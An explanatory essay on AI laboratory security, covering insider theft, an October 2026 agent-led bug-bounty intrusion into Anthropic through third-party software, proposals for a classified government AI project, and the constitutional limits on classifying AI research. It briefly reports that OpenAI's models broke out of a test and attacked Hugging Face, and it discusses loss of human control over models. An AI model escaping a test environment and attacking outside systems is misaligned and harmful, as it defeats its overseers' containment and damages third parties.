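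Classification might not have prevented the theft. Ding had legitimate access to much of what he took, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos. Compartmentation could have kept some of the files from him, since they covered a wide range of hardware and software. But Google also failed to stop him, though he uploaded confidential files for almost a year and someone used his badge while he was in another country. Google could have watched for both without changing how its researchers share their work.

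### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral Systems, a security start-up founded by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, told Anthropic in October 2026 that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Its researchers, who were taking part in Anthropic's bug bounty, first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. They then sent AI agents to look for another way in, and in less than 12 hours the agents got in through flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

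Cathedral said the agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information, job offers and Slack messages in which employees discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners. It said nobody had reached its source code or model weights, and that its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. Anthropic cut off the access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

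Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the consequences for national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, as is normal in the industry. An unnamed senior Trump administration official said that if such a new company could do this, China would probably not find it difficult. According to Inc. Russia's summary of the Washington Post's report, three federal agencies had recently hired Cathedral for security work. Cathedral therefore has a commercial interest in alarming the government, but Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, studied its findings and called them serious.

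Stamos blamed Anthropic's handling of outside software suppliers, which seems a better explanation than openness. Any company with a sales department and a payroll uses such software, even if it does no research. Better defences apparently kept Anthropic's own code and weights safe.

The Slack messages are the exception. In September an Anthropic developer had publicly resigned, complaining that the company was taking unjustified risks by discussing critical work on ordinary messaging services, according to РБК-Україна's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*. OpenAI had lost details of GPT-4 through Slack three years earlier. Researchers have to discuss their ideas, and a secret in a chat message is only as secure as the chat service. On classified projects, staff may discuss secrets only on approved networks, which would have kept these conversations out of Cathedral's reach. A company can adopt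 the same rule voluntarily if it accepts the inconvenience.

### What the laboratories have changed

Security at the laboratories was poor to begin with. In 2024 Gladstone AI, a firm that advises federal agencies, interviewed people from the leading laboratories for a study coordinated with the State Department. It heard of staff who took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work. A security official at one laboratory had dismissed the risk of Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's own, which assumed that a spy would publish what he stole. Gladstone did not name the laboratories, to protect its sources, so outsiders could not check these stories. Google DeepMind responded that it took security seriously.

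By late 2026 some AI laboratories had restricted access to parts of their offices. OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off areas, and it separates private meeting rooms from public ones. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These details come from a Financial Times report, as summarised in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

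The companies have also hired people who worked in counterintelligence or for intelligence agencies. In August 2025 OpenAI made Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, its head of corporate security. It has also recruited from the CIA, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. One of its advisory councils includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA.

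OpenAI made its largest known change in August 2026, when it moved a quarter of its production engineers, who keep its services running, to security work, according to one of Reuters' sources. In early November it announced another round of internal security work and hired Cathedral to attack its systems, a few weeks after Cathedral had embarrassed Anthropic. Hacktron had received a reward of $6,500, but OpenAI has since more than quadrupled its rewards for critical flaws, and an exceptional finding can now earn up to $172,000, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

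Moving engineers to security is the change most likely to stop another break-in like Hacktron's, because those researchers got in through software flaws, which turnstiles would not have prevented. Closed rooms and internal-risk teams are better suited to a case like Ding's or the one prosecutors allege against Alfozan. The companies made these changes without clearances or classified research, so their earlier weakness does not prove that only the government could have made them safer. But they made many of the changes only after someone had broken in or an employee had been charged, and competition still gives them reasons to stop improving security too soon.

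In the filing for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic wrote that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to try. It also warned that foreign governments and competitors could pressure employees after they join, when their background checks are already complete.

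## Proposals for a classified state AI project

AI laboratories improved their security in 2026 while remaining private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who had warned in a memo that China could infiltrate the company, thinks private companies can never make their security good enough. His essay series Situational Awareness, published in June 2024, popularised the idea of a state AI project, in which the government would run or closely direct frontier AI development under military-grade security. Gladstone AI later studied what such a project would need, and a commission that advises Congress recommended a similar project but did not mention secrecy.

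### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner expected AI models to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026, and AI agents to start automating software engineering on a large scale by 2027 or 2028. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, around 2027. Agents would then take over AI research and speed it up enormously, which he called an intelligence explosion. By 2030 this would produce superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. He thought a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war.

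If Aschenbrenner is right, a rival could gain more by stealing from an AI laboratory than from almost anyone else. He thought algorithmic insights needed protection first, because laboratories were already working out the methods they would use to build AGI. Stolen GPT-4 weights, by contrast, would soon be obsolete.

He estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude (about a factor of three) each year, or a factor of 100 over four years. He also estimated that US export controls on chips roughly tripled China's computing costs. On these figures, China could offset the controls by stealing one year's worth of algorithmic insights, provided its own researchers would not have found them anyway.

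He thought weights would matter more later. He most feared the theft of a model that could do AI research, because China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. Protecting weights would require new hardware and differently designed data centres, so he wanted work on it to begin in 2024.

He thought companies could resist ordinary industrial espionage if they tried. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But he did not think a company could resist an intelligence agency that had made it its top target. State hackers had repeatedly broken into Microsoft, and Google DeepMind rated its own protection of model weights at 0 on a scale of 0 to 4. An unnamed security expert estimated that China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash programme, and that only something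 like a government project could reduce the chance of theft below 10 per cent.

The government can do things that companies cannot, such as imprisoning people who leak its secrets. Aschenbrenner wanted:

- data centres with no outside network connection and guards like those at a military base, both for training models and for running them
- researchers working in a SCIF, a sealed facility for handling highly classified information
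- security clearances, constant monitoring and less freedom for staff to leave
- strict compartmentation, and approval from several people before anyone runs code

He accepted that this might slow research. A company that alone accepted a 10 per cent slowdown might lose to its competitors, he argued, but the country would gain if every company accepted it. In his view, keeping 90 per cent of American progress as a national lead is better than having no lead because China has stolen everything. This comparison assumes that China would steal everything without the measures and nothing with them. Strict security might slow research by more than 10 per cent and still let some secrets out.

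In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would take charge by 2027 or 2028, much as it suddenly shut down the country in March 2020 after weeks of ignoring Covid. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's, and did not expect them to become government departments. He left the legal details for "another day".

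As his main historical evidence, he claims that Fermi doomed the German bomb project by agreeing not to publish a graphite measurement. Park and colleagues' work on the German reports weakens this example, because the Germans also lacked a way to make graphite pure enough.

### How his predictions had fared by December 2026

Aschenbrenner has predicted technology better than politics. In May 2026, Dubach judged in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that most of the predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, gained support or were on course. This is one blogger's assessment, but later events support part of it. Aschenbrenner had expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps an AI hacking critical systems by itself, and in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face.

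The government had not responded as he expected. Dubach found no merger of laboratories, no trillions in funding from Congress and no coordinated alliance of democracies, and noted that the government had loosened export controls. By December there was no public sign of the project. The closest official programme is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 with an order comparing it to the Manhattan Project. It builds AI tools for science, partly from government data, and leaves frontier research to the companies.

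Aschenbrenner's deadline for the project has not passed, so he could still be right. His prediction that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China by mid-2026 is harder to judge. Intruders and employees took confidential material, but nobody has shown publicly that China obtained such a breakthrough.

Some critics doubt that such a project is inevitable. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* asks which step in building AGI the United States could stop China from reproducing. It rules out the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, because a few engineers at the AI start-up where the author works built an effective version in a few months. A government has less reason to guard researchers in a secret facility if its rival can easily repeat their work.

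### Gladstone AI's plan

Gladstone AI, the firm that had reported careless security at the laboratories in 2024, spent the next year studying how a government project might work. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), draws on interviews with more than 100 people, including laboratory researchers, intelligence officers, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. Harris and Harris also toured a data centre with former special forces soldiers to look for weaknesses.

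"America's Superintelligence Project", a 2025 report by Gladstone AI, concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. It cites known cases such as Linwei Ding's theft from Google, but its claim about every laboratory rests on interviews with former officials and laboratory staff. Most of them are anonymous and the published text has many redactions, so outsiders cannot check the strongest claims.

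On the tour, one of the soldiers described an attack costing about $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre, and the centre's head of security said repairs would take six months to a year. Cheap additions to the building could block the simplest version of the attack. Classifying research would not address this weakness or American data centres' reliance on Chinese-made electrical parts.

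Researchers also told the Harrises that some insights could make training ten times more efficient and that one expert could explain them to another in ten minutes. Their example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that improved its efficiency more than tenfold with three fairly simple techniques and then published them. The example supports Aschenbrenner's view that insights are valuable, but it weakens the case for secrecy, because a Chinese company developed these methods and was willing to give them away.

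The Harrises recommend new data centres in remote areas, because the teams they consulted doubted that anyone could make existing ones secure enough. They would also move research out of cities such as San Francisco, where spies can hide listening equipment among ordinary offices. Secrecy could protect the work inside the project but not hide its existence, because everyone the Harrises asked agreed that China would notice how much electricity it used.

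Staff would have to disclose their travel history and where their relatives live, and might have to hand over their phones for inspection. According to a senior researcher at one laboratory, well over half of its researchers were born abroad and many are Chinese nationals. The Harrises want to expand a programme that lets national laboratories give foreigners limited access to classified work. They also think the government's Top Secret clearance process is too slow and ignores useful public information, and that good private firms could check people faster and better. Their plan would impose restrictions like those on nuclear weapons staff but avoid much of the clearance system that enforces them.

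The proposed oversight would require several leaders, with separate responsibilities for strategy, security and control of the AI, to approve major decisions. A technical official would report directly to the project's head on whether humans were losing control of the models. Overseers would talk to researchers without going through managers, and researchers would have whistleblower protection and a duty to report problems.

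The government would supervise the project, probably through the Energy Department, while companies did the daily work. The largest cloud companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of the federal discretionary budget. The Harrises therefore want private investors to keep funding more capable models and receive some of the profits, while the government pays for security, control and oversight.

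### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, had already endorsed the general idea. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, submitted on 19 November 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission is well respected in Washington, according to Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, and AI policy researchers noticed the recommendation immediately.

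The commissioners asked Congress for two measures. The first would give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Under the second, the defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which puts government orders for them ahead of other customers'.

The recommendation leaves out classification, security clearances and protection against spies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed it, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the project would have to contract with companies, but that the commission had largely left the method to the executive branch. He compared the project with both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme. The government kept the Manhattan Project secret but ran Apollo largely in public, so the comparison does not settle how secret an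 AI project should be.

When Axios asked about the danger of humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the US government had AGI than China's government. But a government that cannot control its AGI gains little by building it first.

Around the same time, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, also proposed "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*. A few months later, Schmidt helped write one of the best-known arguments against such a project.

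### Andreessen's account of his meetings with officials

The claim that officials considered classifying AI research comes mainly from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who funds AI start-ups. On Bari Weiss's podcast *Honestly* in December 2024, he described meetings with Biden administration officials in Washington that May. He said they told him not to fund AI start-ups, because the government would work closely with two or three large companies and control the technology through them.

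Andreessen said he objected that universities everywhere teach the mathematics behind AI. By his account, the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics of AI if it decided it needed to. He did not report them claiming that a plan was under way.

He did not name the officials in the interview, and former members of the administration have denied the account. Nobody has published minutes, notes or a draft policy that would settle the matter. In July 2024 the Commerce Department advised against restricting open model weights for the time being. That advice is hard to reconcile with a firm plan to put AI under government control, but officials could still have said something different in a private meeting.

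Andreessen had used the nuclear comparison himself two months before the meetings. Hetzner (2024) reports in *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* that he wrote that OpenAI "must be immediately nationalized" because spies could easily steal from it. He then explained that he did not want this and was mocking people who defended closed development while comparing AI to the atomic bomb. Someone at the meetings may have taken the comparison more seriously, or Andreessen may have heard a loose historical remark as a threat. Either way, the existing executive order on classification would not have let officials make private mathematics secret.

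### What the government could do under existing law

A state project could get priority for its supplies fairly easily. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept certain defence orders and fill them before others. The project could use orders with the higher of the Act's two priority ratings, DX, to get chips, transformers or cloud computing ahead of other customers. The Act also gives companies some antitrust protection for cooperative agreements that the government has approved, which would help laboratories that wanted to pool their work.

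These powers do not make research secret, and they might not compel a laboratory to do the research. Under the priority rules, a supplier may reject an order for something it does not normally supply. An AI company that sells access to its models, but not the weights themselves, would have a good argument for refusing an order to hand over the weights. The government can use the Act to demand information, as President Biden did in 2023 when he ordered developers to report on their largest training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

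Contracts are a better way to keep research secret, because they bring a company's new research under ordinary classification and can require approved buildings and cleared staff. But they do not bind laboratories outside the project. To keep a new insight secret through contracts alone, the government would have to bring every laboratory likely to discover it into the project.

If a company refused, the President probably could not take it over without authority from Congress. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked that authority. Even with authority from Congress, the government would have to pay the owners.

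### Who would work there

The laboratories' foreign staff may be the project's biggest practical problem. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (Tschirhart and Stockton, 2025) cites an estimate that nearly half of top AI researchers are originally from China. The government might not be able to complete background checks on many of them. Those who passed could still choose a private company with better pay and no restrictions on where they live. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, predicted that engineers would join a start-up if the government told them to move to rural North Dakota.

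Sella Nevo, who led a RAND study of model security, thinks this objection exaggerates what the project would require. He says most laboratory work does not involve reading a frontier model's full weights, so only small groups would need the strictest isolation. This argument works well for weights but less well for insights, because many people have to understand a method to improve it. Aschenbrenner thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need the important details of any one breakthrough. If so, the project could restrict those details without isolating everyone, although rivals would still most want to hire the few researchers who knew them.

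Nevo also warns that nobody can yet connect a model to the internet and be sure that outsiders cannot extract its secrets by questioning it. The project could keep its best models offline, but then the public would get little use from them. Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian products once the dangerous period is over, as Boeing developed airliners after building bombers. The United States might have to wait years for those benefits, and other countries might develop their own civilian products in the meantime.

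### How rivals might respond

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, China would have good reason to treat an American project close to success as a threat to its survival, and might attack before the project finished. Fear of losing the race would also push the United States to spend less time making sure it could control the system. If the United States won anyway, the small group in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over other Americans too.

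Katzke and Futerman conclude that each country should prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence, provided it can trust the other to comply. They call this a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does best by cheating even if the other cooperates, but they argue that cheating on this agreement would leave both countries worse off because it would restart a race that could destroy them. Their conclusion depends on leaders fearing loss of control and war enough to give up the chance of winning that race.

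*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, accepts that rivals may not trust each other. It argues that a country which saw a rival close to dominance would sabotage the rival's project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The paper calls this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It argues that a huge American project in the desert would be easy for satellites to find and difficult to protect. It instead proposes deterring rivals from seeking dominance, keeping advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and building more chips in the United States.

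This makes strict secrecy risky in a way Aschenbrenner hardly considers. If China can see an American data centre but cannot learn what happens inside, it has to guess how close the project is to superintelligence. A wrong guess could lead to an attack that better information would have prevented.

The Harrises reply that the danger of escalation exists with or without a government project. They expect China to wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal the model, sabotage the company and finish the work itself. They also say that no national security professional they spoke to takes cooperation with China seriously, because the two countries trust each other too little. An agreement would therefore need technical verification, such as tamper-proof monitoring on chips, which the Harrises think is years away.

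The verification point is a serious problem for Katzke and Futerman. The escalation point is less convincing, because the Harrises also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI work from its first day, and American sabotage would give China a reason to retaliate that a private company's research alone does not.

Aschenbrenner argues that a secure lead would make the race safer, because a country that is one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months, can pause to solve safety problems. He would also offer other countries a share in the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. But a lead only helps if the leading country is willing to slow down and work on safety, and that might be difficult for the people running a project created to beat China.

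### Who would control the project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought argue in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that a single project could concentrate power more than competing companies do. Rival laboratories can expose each other's failures, offer customers an alternative and employ researchers who resign in protest. If one project replaced them, its leaders would face fewer limits. Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure that a single project would improve security, because it would give spies one especially valuable target.

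Aschenbrenner thinks private control is more dangerous than government control. He compares it to letting technology executives command nuclear weapons, and says the special arrangements AI companies use to govern themselves collapsed the first time anyone tested them. Courts, elections and soldiers who refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for much longer.

But secrecy weakens some of these restraints, because judges and voters cannot easily respond to decisions they do not know about. AI could weaken others by eventually replacing many of the people who might refuse an order. The Harrises recognise the problem. They want democratic oversight but also say that only a small group should have the information behind major decisions, and they warn that a political appointee who oversaw the project for four years might hold more power than any leader in history.

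Aschenbrenner notes that even the Vice President and Congress did not know about the Manhattan Project, and thinks an AI project should not repeat this. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Senators could then question the officials before they started work, but Congress would also need regular access to the project's secrets to find out what the officials did afterwards.

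## A statute to classify AI research and the courts

Contracts could keep a state AI project's research secret, but a laboratory outside the project could still discover the same methods and publish them. Congress could prevent this by making certain AI findings secret no matter who discovers them, as the Atomic Energy Act does for findings about nuclear weapons. Alex Mark and Aaron Scher considered such a law in their September 2025 paper and asked whether courts would uphold it.

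Mark did most of the work as a research fellow. His mentor, Scher, belongs to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from advanced AI. The institute lists the paper as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). It warns that the subject is outside its team's expertise and calls the analysis "a starting point for future work".

### A wider purpose than stopping spies

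Aschenbrenner wanted secrecy mainly to stop China from stealing American research. Mark and Scher also want to limit misuse, such as a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon, and misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. For these purposes, whether a dangerous method reaches the wrong people through a spy or a conference paper makes little difference. Trade secrecy does not restrain people who want to publish, so the law would have to bind them.

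They also point out that AI has fewer physical barriers than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium as well as the knowledge of how to build it, but the chips needed to train a model can be rented. This makes secrecy more valuable but, as they acknowledge, much harder to enforce. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman with a Top Secret clearance, posted classified documents about the war in Ukraine in an online chat group, and copies had spread widely before the FBI arrested him. A training method posted the same way would be just as hard to recall, and its readers could start using it.

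Secrecy would not stop a laboratory from using its own discovery to build a model it cannot control. Licensing, the other policy that Mark and Scher examine, would address this more directly by requiring a developer to get a federal agency's approval before releasing a powerful model, and perhaps before training it.

### Why Congress would have to act

Mark and Scher found no agency with the authority to classify private AI research. The Defense Production Act is about securing supplies, so it is a poor basis for stopping a publication. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write AI standards but cannot punish anyone for ignoring them.

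An agency that stretched an old statute would face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency argued that its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants allowed it to shift electricity generation from coal to cleaner sources. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly authorised this. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation would also count as a major question.

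In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court also ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Congress would need to name an agency and say plainly that the agency may classify research not done for the government, though it would not have to describe every measure in advance.

The doctrine helps only if someone sues. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in 2026 that President Trump already controls the release of new frontier models without explicit authority from Congress. Informal pressure can work on a handful of companies that want good relations with the White House. It would work much less reliably on thousands of researchers, any of whom could post a paper online.

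### When a court may stop publication

A classification statute would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court ruled for a Minneapolis newspaper that a state court had shut down for accusing local officials of protecting gangsters. The Court ruled this way because it considered the main purpose of press freedom to be preventing censorship before publication. It said the government could still block publication of a few kinds of information, such as the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

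In 1971 the New York Times began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government obtained a temporary order to stop publication, but the Supreme Court ruled for the newspaper by six votes to three. Under the test Mark and Scher take from this case, the government must show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

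They attribute these words to the Court, but Justice Potter Stewart wrote them in a separate opinion that only Justice Byron White joined. The Court's short opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justification. Other judges, including Warren in the *Progressive* case, have borrowed Stewart's wording, but the Supreme Court could adopt a different test for AI without overruling itself.

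Most AI research would fail Stewart's test. Suppose a researcher is about to publish a method that halves the cost of training a model. The damage would not be immediate, because a reader would still need chips, data and months of training, and someone would then have to misuse the result. The damage would not be certain either, because most readers would use the method for ordinary products. The government would have a stronger case for blocking working instructions for removing the safeguards from a model that millions of people already use. Mark and Scher therefore advise Congress to avoid blanket bans on research and to concentrate on dangers that could meet the test.

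They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive power as the atomic bomb's had been. The government could now cite the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. The attack is good evidence that capable models can do damage their developers did not intend, but weak evidence that publishing a particular training method would cause damage.

Mark and Scher expect enforcement of an AI secrecy law to lead to "classic" prior restraints, in which the government forbids someone to publish. A secrecy label does not restrain anyone by itself. The Pentagon Papers were already marked Top Secret when the Times published them, and the government still had to go to court to seek an injunction. A statute would improve its chances in court. Congress had not authorised an injunction against the Times, and Warren called the existence of a specific statute the most vital difference between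 that case and the one before him.

Congress could also rely on punishing people after they publish. Justice White wrote in the Pentagon Papers case that he could uphold convictions on facts that would not justify stopping publication. But officials often avoid leak trials because they may have to reveal more secrets to prove their case. Prosecutions over leaked Restricted Data are especially rare. According to Mark and Scher, prosecutors relied on espionage law even against Ben-Ami Kadish, whom the FBI arrested in 2008 for giving an Israeli agent about 150 documents, some of which contained nuclear weapons data.

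The government can enforce secrecy much more easily against people who have agreed to it. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, and took his profits from a book he had published without approval, even though the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book revealed no classified information. Congress could ask researchers for similar agreements in return for grants or computing time, but those who declined the offer would remain free to publish.

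### Why licensing a release faces an easier test

A licensing agency would also stop some releases in advance, but courts accept what Mark and Scher call an administrative prior restraint if it includes safeguards. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a cinema owner who refused to submit a film to the state's censors. The Supreme Court held that censors must decide quickly, let a judge rule promptly and bear the burden of proving that they may ban a film. Courts also require clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.

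The government needs even fewer safeguards if it does not regulate the content of speech. In 2002 the Court let Chicago require permits for large events in its parks without the *Freedman* safeguards, because the city applied the same rules whatever the event was about. An AI agency that tested whether a model breaks into computers or evades supervision could argue that it, too, was regulating conduct.

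That argument is weaker for a test of whether a model explains how to make a biological weapon, because the result depends on what the text is about. *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment* (Sunstein, 2024) distinguishes between laws that disfavour an opinion, laws that single out a subject and laws that ignore content. A law classifying AI research would have to single out subjects, even if it treated every author's opinions alike. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to such laws, so the government must have a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than that interest requires.

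Mark and Scher think that licensing could pass even this test. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans from training terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack, so perhaps it would not have to prove that an AI catastrophe was near.

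But the Court stressed in that case that the ban covered help coordinated with terrorist groups and left people free to speak independently. A scientist who posts a paper publicly is speaking independently. The ruling therefore supports a ban on supplying models to known terrorists better than it supports a law that keeps research secret.

### Algorithms, weights and speech

A classification law would mostly restrict algorithms, which Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects. People write training code in readable languages such as Python, discuss it with colleagues and learn similar techniques at university. Weights are different because they are billions or trillions of numbers that instruct a machine, and nobody discusses them one by one. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, based on their reading of the ruling in Bernstein's encryption case. That ruling was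 withdrawn and is a weak precedent.

*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) supports part of the comparison. It argues that the training process sets the value of each weight with little direction from a person, and that copyright may therefore not cover weights. The article leaves the free speech question open, and one of its examples counts against the comparison. Developers who want a model to express certain views choose training data that reflect those views and keep adjusting the weights until the model's answers match them.

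A developer could say that its design choices are like an editor's choices about what goes into a newspaper. In *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion published by Marc Andreessen's investment firm, a16z, appellate lawyers consider whether such choices could be protected expression. The firm invests in AI companies, which would benefit if courts ruled that they are.

Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023) that AI companies can speak through their models. They add that courts may not need to decide whether a company has rights in answers it could not predict, because its users have First Amendment rights anyway. But Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with free speech rights is communicating when a model generates text.

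These scholars mostly discuss model outputs. But a ban on publishing weights would also prevent people from running the model and reading its answers, so judges may find it hard to rule on weights without also ruling on outputs.

Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate what software does. An engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but the judge let the prosecution continue. Another judge refused to block restrictions on computer files for printing guns. Mark and Scher conclude that courts care less about whether software is speech than about the government's interest in controlling what it does. That reasoning suits weights, which anyone with enough chips can run, better than it suits a research paper, which has no effect until someone reads it, understands it and builds something.

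### How long the rules would take

If Congress left the details of secrecy to an agency, the agency would normally have to write them as regulations. Mark and Scher describe these main steps:

- The White House reviews the proposed rule for up to 90 days.
- The public comments for 30 to 60 days, or as long as 180 for a complex rule.
- The agency responds to the comments, and the White House reviews the final rule for up to 90 days.

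With a 60-day comment period, these steps take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer comments. The reviews can also run longer. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* gives 120 days as the maximum review time before October 2025. That month, the head of the White House office that does the reviews promised to finish some within 28 or 14 days, but only for deregulation, so the promise would not speed up a new secrecy rule.

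An AI secrecy rule would almost certainly need White House review. Mark and Scher write that the White House reviews rules with an annual economic effect of at least $200 million, while OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026) gives the threshold as $100 million. Rules that raise new legal or policy questions need review even if their economic effect is smaller.

The agency would also need information from laboratories. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, it must get approval from the White House budget office before putting identical questions to ten or more people or organisations. Mark and Scher list these steps:

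| Step | Days |
|---|---:|
| Internal approval of a first public notice | 60 |
| Publication of the first notice | 4 |
| Public comment | 60 |
| Internal approval of a second notice | 60 |
| Publication of the second notice | 4 |
| Preparation of the application | 10 |
| Internal review and submission | 10 |
| Budget office review | 60 |

The stated total of 208 days leaves out the budget office's review, which brings it to 268. But the timetable comes from one agency's guide, and 140 of those days are for the agency's own approvals and preparation. An agency in a hurry could probably shorten that part, and could do the paperwork while writing the rule. It might need to repeat the process whenever a new technique made its questions obsolete.

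Congress could exempt the agency from all these requirements, as Mark and Scher recommend. Federal law already lets agencies skip public comment on rules about military or foreign affairs, or when they have "good cause", such as an emergency. In 2003 aviation officials used the good-cause exception for a rule on revoking the certificates of pilots who posed a security threat, and an appeals court upheld its use. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found in 2012 that agencies issued about a third of the rules it studied without advance notice.

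Relying on the good cause exception would still be risky, because courts interpret it narrowly. A federal judge struck down the government's pandemic mask rule for public transport partly because officials had used the exception improperly. An explicit exemption in the statute would be safer for the agency.

Exemptions would also deny researchers the chance to warn that a rule is vague or that a supposed secret is already in textbooks. A reasonable compromise would let an urgent rule take effect at once but require the agency to collect comments and revise it within six months. Some commenters would need clearances to criticise any parts of the rule that the agency kept secret.

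### Trying out a definition

The hardest part of a classification statute might be deciding what to classify. The Senate bill with a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations offers a starting point for defining a frontier model. Congress would have to approve any change to that definition by joint resolution, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains. A statute based on the Atomic Energy Act might combine this threshold with the following definition:

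> Restricted AI research means all information not already public, whoever produces it, that would enable a competent engineer to:
>
> (a) train a frontier model with at most half the computing power that the best published method needs to reach the same capability; or
>
> (b) remove a frontier model's safeguards against helping users make weapons capable of mass casualties.

Suppose three graduate students find a method that halves the computing power needed to train a small model, which normally takes 10<sup>21</sup> operations. A frontier model takes at least 100,000 times as many, and many methods that work on small models fail on large ones. The students can't afford to test whether theirs works on a frontier model. If it does, their notes have been classified from the beginning, and they may already have broken the law by explaining the idea to a friend at a company. A cautious university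 would send every paper on efficient training to a lawyer. The definition is too broad for researchers who can't tell whether it covers their work.

The definition could miss a method that halves the computing power needed for a company's largest training runs, although it seems to be meant for exactly such methods. Suppose the company's model previously took 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and now takes 0.8 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The new model is below the threshold, so on a literal reading it is not a frontier model and the method is not secret. The company could also divide its discovery into four improvements that each save 16 per cent, so that no single improvement halves the computing power, though together they do.

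Congress could close these gaps if it defined frontier models by their abilities and counted related improvements together. Officials would then have to test models and judge which improvements belong together, which would make the law less predictable. The company might also demand compensation if secrecy stopped it from selling or licensing the method, because the Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution. Mark and Scher set aside the question of compensation.

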